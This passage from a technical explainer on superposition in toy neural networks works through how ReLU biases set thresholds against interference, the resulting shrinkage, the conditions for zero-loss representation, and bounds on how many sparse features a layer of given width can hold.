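where the averages are over active values. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 1.5t. The resulting error is t²/4, compared with t²/3 under the full-strength rule and t² if the directions keep length 1. Lengthening the directions therefore recovers up to three quarters of the damage.

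A trained model in *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) fits the least-squares rule well. The readout in this version of the toy model has its own weights, so the factor that multiplies a feature's own value takes the place of the squared length. With 512 features and p = 0.045, this factor was about 1.29 for every feature, and every bias was about −0.18. For this bias, the least-squares rule predicts a factor of 1.27, and the full-strength rule predicts 1.18.

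### Weak signals pay the price

The threshold in this model also changes true signals. Without interference, a feature with value x produces the output 1.29x − 0.18, which the ReLU sets to zero when x is below 0.14. A value of 0.3 comes out as 0.21, a value of 0.62 is unchanged, and a value of 1 comes out as 1.11. This weakening of small and middling signals is called shrinkage. Longer directions can reduce the average error, but they can't restore a value that the ReLU has set to zero.

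Shrinkage is unavoidable here because a weak true signal can be the same size as a false one. If features are simply on or off, every true signal has the same strength, and a single rescaling can undo the shrinkage. In the pentagon, a bias of −0.447 with squared length 1.447 then gives exactly the right output whenever one feature is active, with a readout of 1 for that feature and 0 for its neighbours.

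Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a larger example with 50 on/off features, six of them active, in 25 dimensions. Every pair of directions has an inner product of either 1/7 or −1/7, so the readout of an inactive feature can't exceed 6/7. Here all six active features have readouts above 6/7, so a bias of −6/7 separates them perfectly from the inactive ones. The active features' outputs are then too small, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues multiply them by 7/3. For example, a readout of 8/7 becomes 2/7 after the bias and 2/3 after the rescaling. The network doesn't need an extra step to rescale, because multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output by α.

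They also give a bias for the case where on/off features are active at random:

bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

The second term cancels the average interference. After that correction, the readout averages 0 when feature i is off and ‖wᵢ‖² when it is on. The first term sets the threshold halfway between these two values. If the directions have length 1, doubling the output brings the active features back to about 1.

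This halfway threshold does not depend on how rare the features are, apart from the small correction. It suits a detector that only has to put every feature on the correct side of the threshold. When the goal is to minimise squared error on values of varying strength, a high threshold adds error each time a feature is active, so the best threshold depends on p.

### Why rarer features need a higher threshold relative to the noise

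In a large model, a feature may overlap slightly with every other feature. Its interference is then a sum of many small positive and negative contributions, which tends to follow a normal distribution. Cowsik and colleagues checked this in trained models with up to 8,192 features, all with the same statistics. As models grew, it became clearer that no small group of overlaps dominated the interference. They also built artificial weights from a table of +1s and −1s, tuning only the signal factor and the bias. These weights had essentially the same loss as the trained ones. In these models, the individual overlaps matter only through the size of the noise they produce.

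Call the standard deviation of this noise τ. The variance of one feature's value is p/3 − p²/4, and the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps with the other features is n/m − 1 for unit directions, so at best

τ² = (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The threshold has to depend on p because when features are rarer, there are more inactive ones for each active one, so the network has to remove a larger fraction of the noise. If 50 of 10,000 features are active, a threshold of zero lets about half of the 9,950 inactive ones produce a false signal. A threshold of τ reduces that number to about 1,580, 2τ to about 230, and 3τ to about 13.

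The best threshold balances this gain against shrinkage. Write it as t = βτ, so that β measures the threshold in units of the noise. When the noise is small compared with true signals, the expected error per feature is approximately

τ² [ G(β) + p(1 + β²/4) ]

G(β) is the average of ReLU(z − β)² for a standard normal variable z, and it accounts for false signals on inactive features. The 1 accounts for the noise that remains on an active feature, and β²/4 accounts for that feature's shrinkage error after the directions have lengthened. Guo and colleagues derived this expression for general distributions of active values. The factor of 1/4 applies when those values are spread evenly from zero upwards.

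Raising β reduces the first term and increases the last. The two effects balance when

E[ReLU(z − β)] = pβ/4

For large β, the left side is close to e^(−β²/2) / (√(2π) β²). Since the exponential changes much faster than any power of β, it has to be roughly proportional to p, and solving e^(−β²/2) = p gives

β ≈ √(2 log(1/p))

with the natural logarithm. The best threshold is therefore roughly the noise scale times √(2 log(1/p)). Cowsik and colleagues reached the same dependence on p, without the constant, by asking how high the threshold must be for the false signals to become negligible.

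Solving the balance condition numerically shows how rough this is:

| p | Best β | √(2 log(1/p)) | Total error, in units of pτ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.16 | 3.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3.40 | 4.29 | 4.3 |
| 0.000001 | 4.40 | 5.26 | 6.3 |

The simple formula has the right trend but is 40% too high at p = 0.01 and still 19% too high at p = 10⁻⁶. It ignores the powers of β, which favour a lower threshold. In the example with 50 active features out of 10,000, the best threshold is about 2.4τ. It lets through roughly 90 false signals, more than the number of true signals. The false signals add little to the loss because they exceed the threshold by only about a third of τ on average, and the loss squares their size.

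A higher β does not always mean a more negative bias, because the noise scale τ also depends on p. With n and m fixed, rarer features produce less noise. At ten features per dimension, the threshold falls from about 0.15 at p = 0.001 to about 0.06 at p = 0.0001, even though it rises in units of the noise. If n grows as p falls, so that the average number of active features stays the same, τ barely changes and the threshold rises in absolute terms too. (How trained biases vary with firing probability within one model is part of the question of which features a network leaves out.)

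In this calculation, at p = 0.001, about 12% of the remaining error comes from false signals on inactive features, about 30% from noise on active features, and about 59% from shrinkage. Cowsik and colleagues similarly concluded that the main error is in the values of active features, not in deciding which features are active. Both results rely on the normal approximation, which Guo and colleagues say overestimates how much interference leaks through the ReLU. The approximation also fails for small shapes like the pentagon, where a feature's interference comes from a few large overlaps.

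### A threshold can hide a feature without removing it

The bias and the ReLU act on the readout and don't change the hidden layer, so a feature can have an output of zero while its value still affects the hidden layer. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using small models with 16 features, four dimensions, and separate weights for the encoder and the readout. Each feature was active with probability 0.1. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions and trained the readout to reconstruct all the features. Then they kept the encoder fixed and continued training with a penalty on the output for B.

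The output for B fell to zero on almost every input. The AUROC measures whether that output still carried information about B. It is the chance that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without B, so guessing would give 0.5. After the penalty, the average AUROC over 100 models was 0.505. Restoring only B's bias to its value from before the penalty raised the AUROC to 0.815. The readout weights still picked up a usable signal for B, but the more negative bias had kept it below the threshold.

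The restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a cut-off that allowed about 1% false alarms. A bias shifts every readout by the same amount, so it can reveal differences between readouts that the ReLU had set to zero, but it can't change their order.

Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which turns negative readouts into positive ones. This made the output larger, but the AUROC fell to 0.159, far below chance. The most negative readouts came from inputs containing A, so the altered model reported B mainly when A was present.

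These results depend on keeping the encoder fixed. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the readout, the stored signal itself weakened. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501. In a separate test, Samanta and colleagues found that training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's own output, could also weaken B's contribution to the hidden layer.

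### GELU and thresholds that do not shrink

The GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the pentagon without a bias, with one feature at full strength, the readouts before the activation function are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the others. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0.31 and 0, whereas a GELU turns them into 0.84, 0.19 and −0.17. The GELU reduces the positive interference, but it also weakens the true signal and leaves some of the negative interference.

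Samanta and colleagues repeated their experiment with a GELU at the output. The penalty reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, nearly as completely as with the ReLU, but the AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. A GELU still gives different outputs for different slightly negative readouts, so it preserves their order. Restoring the bias made the outputs larger without improving the AUROC. So a near-zero GELU output may keep all the information in the readout, whereas a near-zero ReLU output can lose all of it.

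It is less clear how much the choice of activation function affects which features share dimensions. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams looked "quite different depending on the activation function". Scherlis and colleagues, including Sachan, later found the same broad pattern for squares, ReLUs and GELUs. But changing the activation function in their model also changed the function that the network had to compute, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation. The diagrams also show how much of a dimension each feature gets but do not show how accurately the feature can be read back.

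A third option is a threshold function that outputs zero below a cut-off and leaves larger readouts unchanged. Some sparse autoencoders use such a function, called JumpReLU. In the pentagon with unit directions and one active feature, the best cut-off is 0.31, the largest false signal that a neighbour can receive. This cut-off removes all interference and leaves every value above 0.31 exactly right. The only error comes from deleting weaker values. It averages 0.309³/3, or about 0.010, compared with 0.016 for the best ReLU and bias. However, this function deletes more of the weak signals, since the best ReLU deletes only values below about 0.20.

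Such changes can achieve only so much in a large model. The readout for a feature contains the true value plus noise, and a function of this sum alone can't separate the two. An error of about τ² therefore remains whenever a feature is active, which adds about pτ² to the average error. Cowsik and colleagues used this argument to show that no activation function applied to each readout separately can improve on the ReLU by more than a constant factor. They extended the argument to functions that keep only a selected set of readouts.

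"Constant" is slightly too strong, because their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p). In the last column of the table above, the error with a ReLU is 2.5 times the unavoidable noise at p = 0.01 and 6.3 times at p = one in a million, mostly because of shrinkage. A threshold that does not shrink the signals above it could remove much of this excess, though not the noise itself, if the noise were small enough that few true signals fell near the cut-off.

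### What happens without a bias?

Removing the bias does little harm when features are stored in opposite pairs, but much more when many features overlap slightly. In the second case, about half of all inactive features produce a false signal, and the network can reduce these signals only by shortening the feature directions, which also weakens the true signals.

With squared length s, the expected error per feature is roughly

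s²τ²/2 + p(1 − s)²/3

For rare features, τ² is close to (p/3)(n/m − 1), so both terms are proportional to p and the best s does not depend on it. At that s, the share of each feature's variance left unexplained is

(n − m)/(n + m)

With ten features per dimension, 82% is left unexplained, however rare the features are. Storing 2m features as opposite pairs and dropping the rest would do slightly better, leaving 80% unexplained on average when features are very rare. Under the same noise model, the best bias reduces the unexplained share to about 4% at p = 0.001. In this calculation, rarity makes it worthwhile for many features to overlap slightly only because a threshold can remove most of the resulting noise while adding little error.

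A network could in principle make up for a missing bias by arranging its directions so that the average interference is negative, but in the tied toy model this effect is far too weak. The overlaps of a unit direction with all the others add up to no less than −1 on average, so the mean interference can't be lower than −p/2 for a typical feature. At p = 0.001 that is −0.0005, whereas the threshold needs to be around 0.15.

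Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a second ReLU on the hidden layer, and this model did develop a substitute for a bias. When its hidden neurons had biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. When the researchers removed those biases but supplied enough features, the model simulated a bias by averaging over many features. This substitute helped the model avoid the hidden ReLU's threshold rather than create one, and the researchers considered it a significant weakness of the model.

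## Can rarely active features be represented with zero loss?

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions with zero loss, but only if some of those features are never active together. Rare activity is not enough, because zero loss requires exact reconstruction of every input that has positive probability. If the network reconstructs one pair of active features wrongly, the loss is above zero, even if that pair occurs in only one input in a billion. The number of features that fit also depends on whether they are binary or vary in strength, and on whether the readout must use the same directions that encode the features.

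### On/off features that never occur together

Features are easiest to represent with zero loss when each is either 0 or 1 and at most one is active on any input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, argues that fixed phrases nearly meet these conditions. "Social security" and "prime factors" can't both end at the same place in a text, and each is either there or not.

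The same work describes how to fit any number n of such features into two dimensions. The feature directions sit at equal angles around a circle, all with the same length r and the same bias b. If only feature i is active, its own readout before the ReLU is r² + b. The readout of its nearest neighbours is r² cos(2π/n) + b, and every other readout is lower. For an exact output, the first number has to be 1 and the second can't be above 0. Setting the second to exactly 0 and subtracting gives

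r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))

For five or more features the bias is negative, so an input with no active feature also gives the right output. (Three or four features need no bias, and directions of length 1 are enough.)

With n = 12, the squared radius is about 7.46 and the bias about −6.46. An active feature's readout is 7.46 − 6.46 = 1. Its neighbours receive 7.46 × 0.866 = 6.46, which the bias cancels exactly.

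The weights grow quickly with n. A hundred features need a squared radius of about 507, and 10,000 need about five million. At that size, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are half a unit apart, so a computer can't reliably get 1 by subtracting one from another. Representing any number of features this way therefore requires unlimited precision. With more dimensions, the weights can be much smaller. The formulas work for any set of distinct directions of equal length if we replace cos(2π/n) with the cosine of the smallest angle between two of them. For example, twelve directions in three dimensions can point to the corners of an icosahedron, where this cosine is 0.447, the squared length is 1.81 and the bias is −0.81.

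The circle fails badly if two features occur together. When two neighbours among the twelve are active, each has a readout of 7.46 + 6.46 − 6.46 = 7.46 instead of 1. The absent feature on either side of the pair has a readout of 3.73 instead of 0. Two active features on opposite sides of the circle cancel, and every output is zero. These errors don't add to the loss as long as such inputs never occur.

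### Graded strengths

The circle also fails if features vary in strength. A feature with value 0.9 has a readout of 7.46 × 0.9 − 6.46, or about 0.25, and any value below 0.87 has a readout of zero.

No other choice of length and bias in the tied model avoids this. If feature i is active alone, an exact output requires

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² x + bᵢ) = x

for every value x that the feature can take. Two different positive values are enough to fix a straight line, so the slope has to be 1 and the intercept 0. Each direction therefore has length 1 and each bias is zero. Without a bias, nothing can remove a positive false signal, so no two directions may have a positive overlap.

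In m dimensions, there can be at most 2m directions if no two of them overlap positively. To see why, suppose we pick one direction u and split every other direction into a part along u and a part at right angles to it. The parts along u are zero or point away from u, so the overlap between any two of them is zero or positive. Since the total overlap of two directions can't be positive, the overlap of their right-angle parts can't be positive either. The right-angle parts therefore meet the same condition in m − 1 dimensions. Only u and the direction exactly opposite it have no right-angle part, so going down one dimension removes at most two directions. A line holds at most two directions, so m dimensions hold at most 2m.

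Opposite pairs of features along m perpendicular axes reach this limit, which is four features in two dimensions. The loss formula that Chen and colleagues derived for one active feature gives exactly zero for four features in a square. Their pentagon and hexagon, with five and six features, exceed the limit, so the losses are above zero, at 0.016 and 0.048 respectively.

So the tied model can hold any number of on/off features in two dimensions but only four graded ones. Some real features are hard to classify as on/off or graded. Whether a text is in French has a yes-or-no answer, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that it may behave like a graded feature inside a network, because the network has to add up many small pieces of evidence. The presence of a phrase such as "social security" is closer to a true on/off feature.

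### A separate readout removes the limit

The limit of 2m comes partly from the tied readout. In the version of the toy model that Cowsik and colleagues studied, each feature i has its own readout direction vᵢ, so its output is ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ). For this output to be exact at every strength, the bias must still be zero, but the other conditions become vᵢ·wᵢ = 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ ≤ 0 for every other feature j.

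In two dimensions, this freedom doesn't help. Each feature needs a line through the origin with its own direction on one side and all the others on the other side or on the line itself. The angles between each direction and its two neighbors must then add up to at least 180 degrees. Adding these sums over all n features counts every angle twice, for a total of 720 degrees. So 180n is at most 720, and n is at most four.

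In three dimensions, there is no limit. We can take the circle and lift it into a cone:

wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1)

vᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, −c) / (1 − c)

where θᵢ = 2πi/n and c = cos(2π/n). The overlap between a readout direction and a feature direction is

vᵢ·wⱼ = (cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − c) / (1 − c)

The readout for feature j is 1 when j = i, 0 for the two neighbours of i and negative for all other features. Scaling the active feature by any positive number scales every readout by the same number, so the output is exact at every strength.

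This works because the third coordinate of the hidden layer contains the strength of whichever feature is active, and the readout subtracts a multiple of it. This replaces the fixed bias of the circle with a threshold proportional to that strength. The tied model can't do this, because a third coordinate shared by all the feature directions would add to the overlap between every pair of them. The precision problem remains, since the readout weights still grow roughly as n².

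### Features that sometimes occur together

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and the network must avoid outputting another, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the network must output each at the correct strength. The constructions above remove all alternating interference but do not address simultaneous interference. Zero loss is much harder to achieve when two features can occur together.

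Suppose that on/off features i and j are sometimes active alone and sometimes together, with everything else absent. The tied model then has to satisfy

‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ = 1

‖wᵢ‖² + wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ = 1

and subtracting one line from the other gives wᵢ·wⱼ = 0. The ReLU can't help, because the right answer is positive on both inputs and the ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged. Making the features graded doesn't help either, because the readout for i would still shift with the value of j.

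For zero loss, two features that can occur together must have directions at right angles. If every pair can occur together, all n feature directions are at right angles to one another, so n can't exceed the number of dimensions, m.

A separate readout doesn't change this result. The same subtraction gives vᵢ·wⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j, while vᵢ·wᵢ has to be positive for the network to distinguish when feature i is present from when it is absent. The n × n matrix of these products is therefore diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so its rank is n. But it is also the product of an n × m matrix and an m × n matrix, so its rank is at most m, which means n can't exceed m.

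The argument holds only if each feature sometimes occurs without the other. Two features that are always active together with the same value can share one direction without loss, because they are effectively a single feature.

A layer can still represent more features than it has dimensions with zero loss if the features co-occur in a suitable pattern. Suppose there are ten properties, such as colour or month, each with twelve mutually exclusive options, and every option is an on/off feature. If each property's options are arranged around a circle in its own two-dimensional plane, at right angles to the other planes, the layer represents 120 features exactly in 20 dimensions, with up to ten active at once. The right angles prevent interference between properties, and the strong interference within a property causes no loss because its options never occur together.

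### Presence without exact values

For on/off features, it may be enough to know which are present, even if the outputs aren't exactly 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a simple test of whether the tied model can identify them for every input with at most k active features. For each feature i, the test adds its k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones. Some bias makes the output positive for exactly the features that are present if and only if this total is less than ‖wᵢ‖² for every feature.

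The test is whether a threshold fits between the highest readout of an absent feature and the lowest readout of a present one. The highest readout occurs when the k active features are the ones that overlap most positively with the absent feature. The lowest occurs when the other k − 1 active features are the ones that overlap most negatively with the present feature.

In their arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, the overlap between any two features is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features (k = 3), the total is at most 5/7, so the test succeeds. With four, the maximum is 1, so the test fails. The arrangement therefore guarantees correct detection only when at most three features are active. Their example with six works because those six happen to be a favourable combination.

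Even with three active features, the output values are not exact. With a bias of −3/7, an active feature's output ranges from 2/7 to 6/7, depending on which other features are active, and no single rescaling turns all of these values into 1. Replacing the ReLU with a step function, which outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, would fix this. This layer could then represent on/off features with zero loss when at most three are active, even though the features overlap.

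However, a step function can't achieve zero loss for independent features when there are more features (n) than hidden dimensions (m). Independent features can occur in any combination, so each of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations needs its own region of the hidden space. Each feature's threshold divides that space along one flat boundary, and n flat boundaries in m dimensions produce fewer than 2ⁿ regions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three features have eight combinations.

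These limits apply to readouts with one threshold per feature. A more elaborate decoder could recover on/off features even from a single number if their directions had lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because every combination of active features would then have a different sum. For independent features with graded strengths, no decoder can be exact when n exceeds m, because different inputs with positive probability density share the same hidden state.

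### How close can independent features come to zero loss?

Independent features can all be active at once, so the ReLU model's loss is above zero whenever n exceeds m and p is positive. The raw loss approaches zero as p falls, but so does the loss of a network that stores nothing. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the normalised error also approaches zero.

For two features in opposite directions, the normalised error is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is active, so the error approaches zero as p does. Shi and colleagues use this to set a limit on p. If we allow a normalised error of ε, the pair qualifies as superposition when p is at most ε/(1 + ε). For a tolerance of 5%, the limit is about 0.048.

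Twelve on/off features on a circle need to be much rarer. Adding up the errors over all 66 pairs gives a raw loss of about 2,580p², or a normalised error of about 215p, so p has to be under about 0.00023 to get the error below 5%. Nearly all of this error comes from pairs of features close to each other on the circle, which produce very large readouts when both are active.

The three-dimensional cone does better with the same twelve features, because every overlap between a readout and another feature's direction is zero or negative. An absent feature therefore never produces a false signal, however many others are active. Two neighbours can be active together without error. A feature's output is lost only when one of its nine non-neighbours is active, so the normalised error is about 9p.

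In the tied model with graded features, by contrast, some error remains if n is larger than 2m, even when only one feature is active, and making features rarer doesn't remove it. Extreme weights can't bring the error arbitrarily close to zero either, because an active feature's output is nearly right only if its direction has length close to 1 and its bias is close to 0. For very small p, almost every non-empty input has one active feature, so we can use the losses Chen and colleagues found. Dividing them by the average squared value of 1/3 gives a normalised error of about 5% for the pentagon and 14% for the hexagon.

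With the number of features held fixed, the cases compare as follows:

| Readout and features | Most features with zero loss, one active at a time | Normalised error of independent features as p approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied, on/off, two or more dimensions | No limit | Approaches 0 |
| Tied, graded | 2m | Approaches 0 only if n is at most 2m |
| Separate readout, graded, three or more dimensions | No limit | Approaches 0 |

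These results depend on the ReLU. With the cubed readouts of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, a layer can remove at most a constant times pm³ of the loss, and the loss with nothing stored is proportional to pn. The network can therefore explain at most a constant times m³/n of the variance, whatever p is. If n is far larger than m³, nearly all the variance stays unexplained, even though the loss becomes tiny as p falls.

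### Why a small loss proves little

The raw loss can be tiny just because the features are rarely active. The table below shows this for three tied networks, each with twelve independent on/off features and two dimensions. The first stores no features and outputs each feature's average. The second stores four features as two opposite pairs and outputs the averages of the other eight. The third uses the circle of twelve features.

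| p | Raw loss, none stored | Raw loss, four stored | Raw loss, circle of twelve | Normalised error, circle of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | 0.0026 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00120 | 0.00080 | 0.000026 | 0.021 |

At p = 0.0001, the network that stores nothing has a raw loss of 0.0012. This is less than half the circle's loss at p = 0.001, even though the circle explains about 79% of the variance at that value of p. In every row, the normalised error is 1 for the network that stores nothing and about 0.67 for the network that stores four features.

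At p = 0.01, the circle has a higher loss than storing nothing, because features occur together too often and its errors are too large. Shorter directions and a weaker bias would reduce these errors. The circle has a lower loss than storing four features only when p is below about 0.003.

Errors that require two active features shrink in proportion to p² as p falls. If the raw loss falls only in proportion to p, some errors must occur when just one feature is active.

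Because these losses are so small, mean squared error can favour superposition only very weakly in experiments. Storing a graded feature with p = 0.0001 lowers the expected squared error by at most about 0.00003, and even a mild penalty on large weights could outweigh that. In a LessWrong post, Linda and a co-author argue that mean squared error gives a network no incentive to store features in superposition, so the network will probably learn another solution if anything else in the set-up favours one. This is too strong as a general claim, because storing two rare features in opposite directions clearly lowers the mean squared error.

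### Zero loss on a finite set of inputs

The loss measured on a test set can be exactly zero even when the expected loss is not. In the circle of twelve features with p = 0.0001, two or more features are active together on only about one input in 1.5 million. A test set of 100,000 inputs would contain about 120 with an active feature, but there is about a 94% chance that it would contain none with two or more. The raw loss and the normalised error would then both be measured as zero, although the true normalised error is about 2%. To estimate the error properly, researchers need to calculate it from the distribution or deliberately include inputs on which features occur together.

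A network can also reach zero loss on its training data without representing the underlying features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied the toy model with 10,000 features, about ten of them active in each example, and in many experiments only two hidden dimensions. They noted that, with unlimited precision, the model can memorise any number of training examples if the examples all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

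This construction uses the circle again, with whole examples in place of features. Feature values are never negative, so two examples at right angles share no active features. We give each example its own point on the circle. Each feature then takes the direction of the one example in which it is active, multiplied by its value in that example. Its bias is the circle's bias multiplied by the same value. When the network receives a training example, it outputs the correct values for the features active in that example and zero for all the others.

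The training loss is then exactly zero, but the network has stored only which features occurred together in the training examples. If a new input contains features from several of those examples, the output is generally wrong. The expected loss must still be above zero, because the 10,000 features are independent and the layer has only two dimensions.

These constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues found that training by gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, was much more difficult with two hidden dimensions than with three. To get clean pentagons, they had to train each model several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

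## How many rarely active features can a layer hold?

The number depends on how the network reads the features and on what counts as success. A layer of width m can hold a number of nearly perpendicular directions that grows exponentially with m. But the network has to read features while several are active at once, which limits the number of active features k much more tightly than the total number n. If each feature has a fixed firing probability p, then k grows with n, so n can grow only about as fast as m.

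### Nearly perpendicular directions

At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but allowing a small overlap changes the count enormously. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument. Fill each feature direction with random entries of +1/√m or −1/√m, so that its length is 1. The inner product of two such directions is then the average of m random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so all of them stay within μ with probability at least one half if

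n² e^(−mμ²/2) ≤ 1/2

With 4,096 dimensions and a permitted overlap of 0.1, this allows about 20,000 directions. With 8,192 dimensions, it allows more than 500 million. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of directions.

The overlaps can't all be arbitrarily small, though. The squared overlaps of n unit directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least as big as the root of this average, which gives the Welch bound:

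max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

If a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, some pair of features must overlap by at least 0.030. With a million features, this bound rises only to 0.032. When the number of features n is much larger than the number of dimensions m, the bound is close to 1/√m and barely depends on n.

Only an equiangular tight frame meets the bound exactly. In such a frame, every pair of directions has an overlap of the same size, and the directions cover the space evenly. The earlier example of 50 features in 25 dimensions is one. These frames exist only for certain combinations of n and m, and never when n exceeds m(m + 1)/2.

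Random directions have a larger maximum overlap, about 0.18 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, but their average squared overlap is close to the minimum. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a related bound for a linear readout with its own weights. It depends on the leverage of a feature, ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, which is roughly the share of the layer's dimensions available to feature i. The leverages of all n features add up to m, the number of dimensions. If a linear readout returns feature i at full strength, the squares of the readout's overlaps with all the other features add up to at least 1/ℓᵢ − 1. Summed over all features, this lower bound is smallest when every feature has the same leverage, m/n.

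Random directions come very close to this minimum. In seven random arrangements, Borobia and colleagues measured average squared interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. They also examined 40 weight matrices from released models, including 24 from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. All 40 had more interference than the random arrangements, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum. Being close to the minimum is therefore not evidence that training has found a clever arrangement.

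### One fixed linear map

Suppose the readout is linear, with no bias or activation function, and must return every feature's value to within ε whenever at most k features are active and all values lie between −1 and 1. This is easier than exact reconstruction because it allows small errors.

Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log n is enough to hold n features when k are active at once. If every overlap between feature directions is below ε/k, the total interference from k active features can't exceed ε, and the random construction produces directions with overlaps this small. For a million features and ε = 0.5, their argument gives a width of about 22,700 with ten active features and about 90,600 with 20.

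They also proved that no linear readout can do much better. The width must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

for fixed ε, provided n is large enough compared with k. The proof allows the readout to have its own weights V. The table of products VᵀW has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. An earlier theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if m is too small. This already rules out some readouts, but one interfering pair is not enough to defeat a readout that tolerates small errors.

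Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every group of about n/(4k) features. Each group must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, then implies that so many pairs interfere that some feature's readout must respond too strongly to at least 2k others. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, their contributions add up to more than ε.

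When a layer's features are read with separate readout weights, the overlaps between feature directions can be a misleading guide to how accurately the features can be read. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions point almost the same way, yet a linear map still reads every feature accurately. They add one large vector to every feature direction and another vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout direction. These additions hardly affect the readouts, because accuracy depends on the overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's readout direction. If all the feature and readout vectors must have length close to 1, such arrangements are impossible, and the overlaps between feature directions are informative again.

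Most inputs are much easier than the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random unit directions and an active set chosen without reference to them. Without noise, all readouts are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features, ten active ones, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 1,530 dimensions instead of 22,700. Doubling k doubles the width instead of quadrupling it. Vompa compared predicted failure rates with simulations of up to 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A normal approximation became accurate as failures became rare.

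This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear model gains nothing by storing more than m features, because that result is about total squared error, while here each readout only has to be within 0.5 of the correct value. With ten of the million on/off features active in 22,700 dimensions, the squared interference on each readout averages only 10/22,700, or 0.00044, but over a million readouts it adds up to about 440. A network that always outputs zero would have a squared error of 10. So a linear readout can be within 0.5 on every feature and still have 44 times the squared error of storing nothing. A threshold at 0.5 would remove all the interference on inactive features.

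### Searching for the sparsest explanation

A readout that searches for a sparse input can work with far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a field that grew out of work by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others in the mid-2000s, studies this kind of recovery. Many inputs may produce the same hidden state, and one standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

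The triangle of red, green and blue shows how this can help. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the tied ReLU readout returned 0.8 for red and zero for green. But only inputs of the form (1 + c, 0.4 + c, c) produce this hidden state. If values can't be negative, c must be at least zero, and the sum 1.4 + 3c is smallest when c is zero, so the search recovers both values exactly.

In general, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every input with at most k of n features active, including their exact values. Some intuition for the formula is that the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n is about the same size. For a million features with ten active, k log(n/k) is about 115, before multiplying by a constant.

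This guarantee holds only for suitable directions. A common condition is that W approximately preserves the length of every input with at most 2k active features, so that two different sparse inputs can't have nearly the same hidden state. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability at this width.

The search also requires solving a new optimisation problem for each input, which a single neuron can't do. Some methods work in several steps. Iterative hard thresholding, for example, makes a first estimate and keeps the k largest values. It then compares the hidden state they would produce with the real one, corrects the estimate, and repeats. Vompa notes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out similar methods. A network could therefore store features that can't be recovered by one layer's readout but could be recovered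 over several layers.

### One threshold

The toy model's readout is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, so its abilities lie between these two cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when this readout identifies exactly which on/off features are active, regardless of the values it outputs.

Suppose the inputs are random, with each feature active independently with probability p. With the halfway bias described earlier, the readout identifies all the active features with high probability when their average number is at most on the order of m/log n. This result requires that the feature directions cover the space evenly and that their largest overlap be much smaller than 1/log n.

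The theorem's constants are conservative. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem covers an average of only 3.6 active features, even if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound allows.

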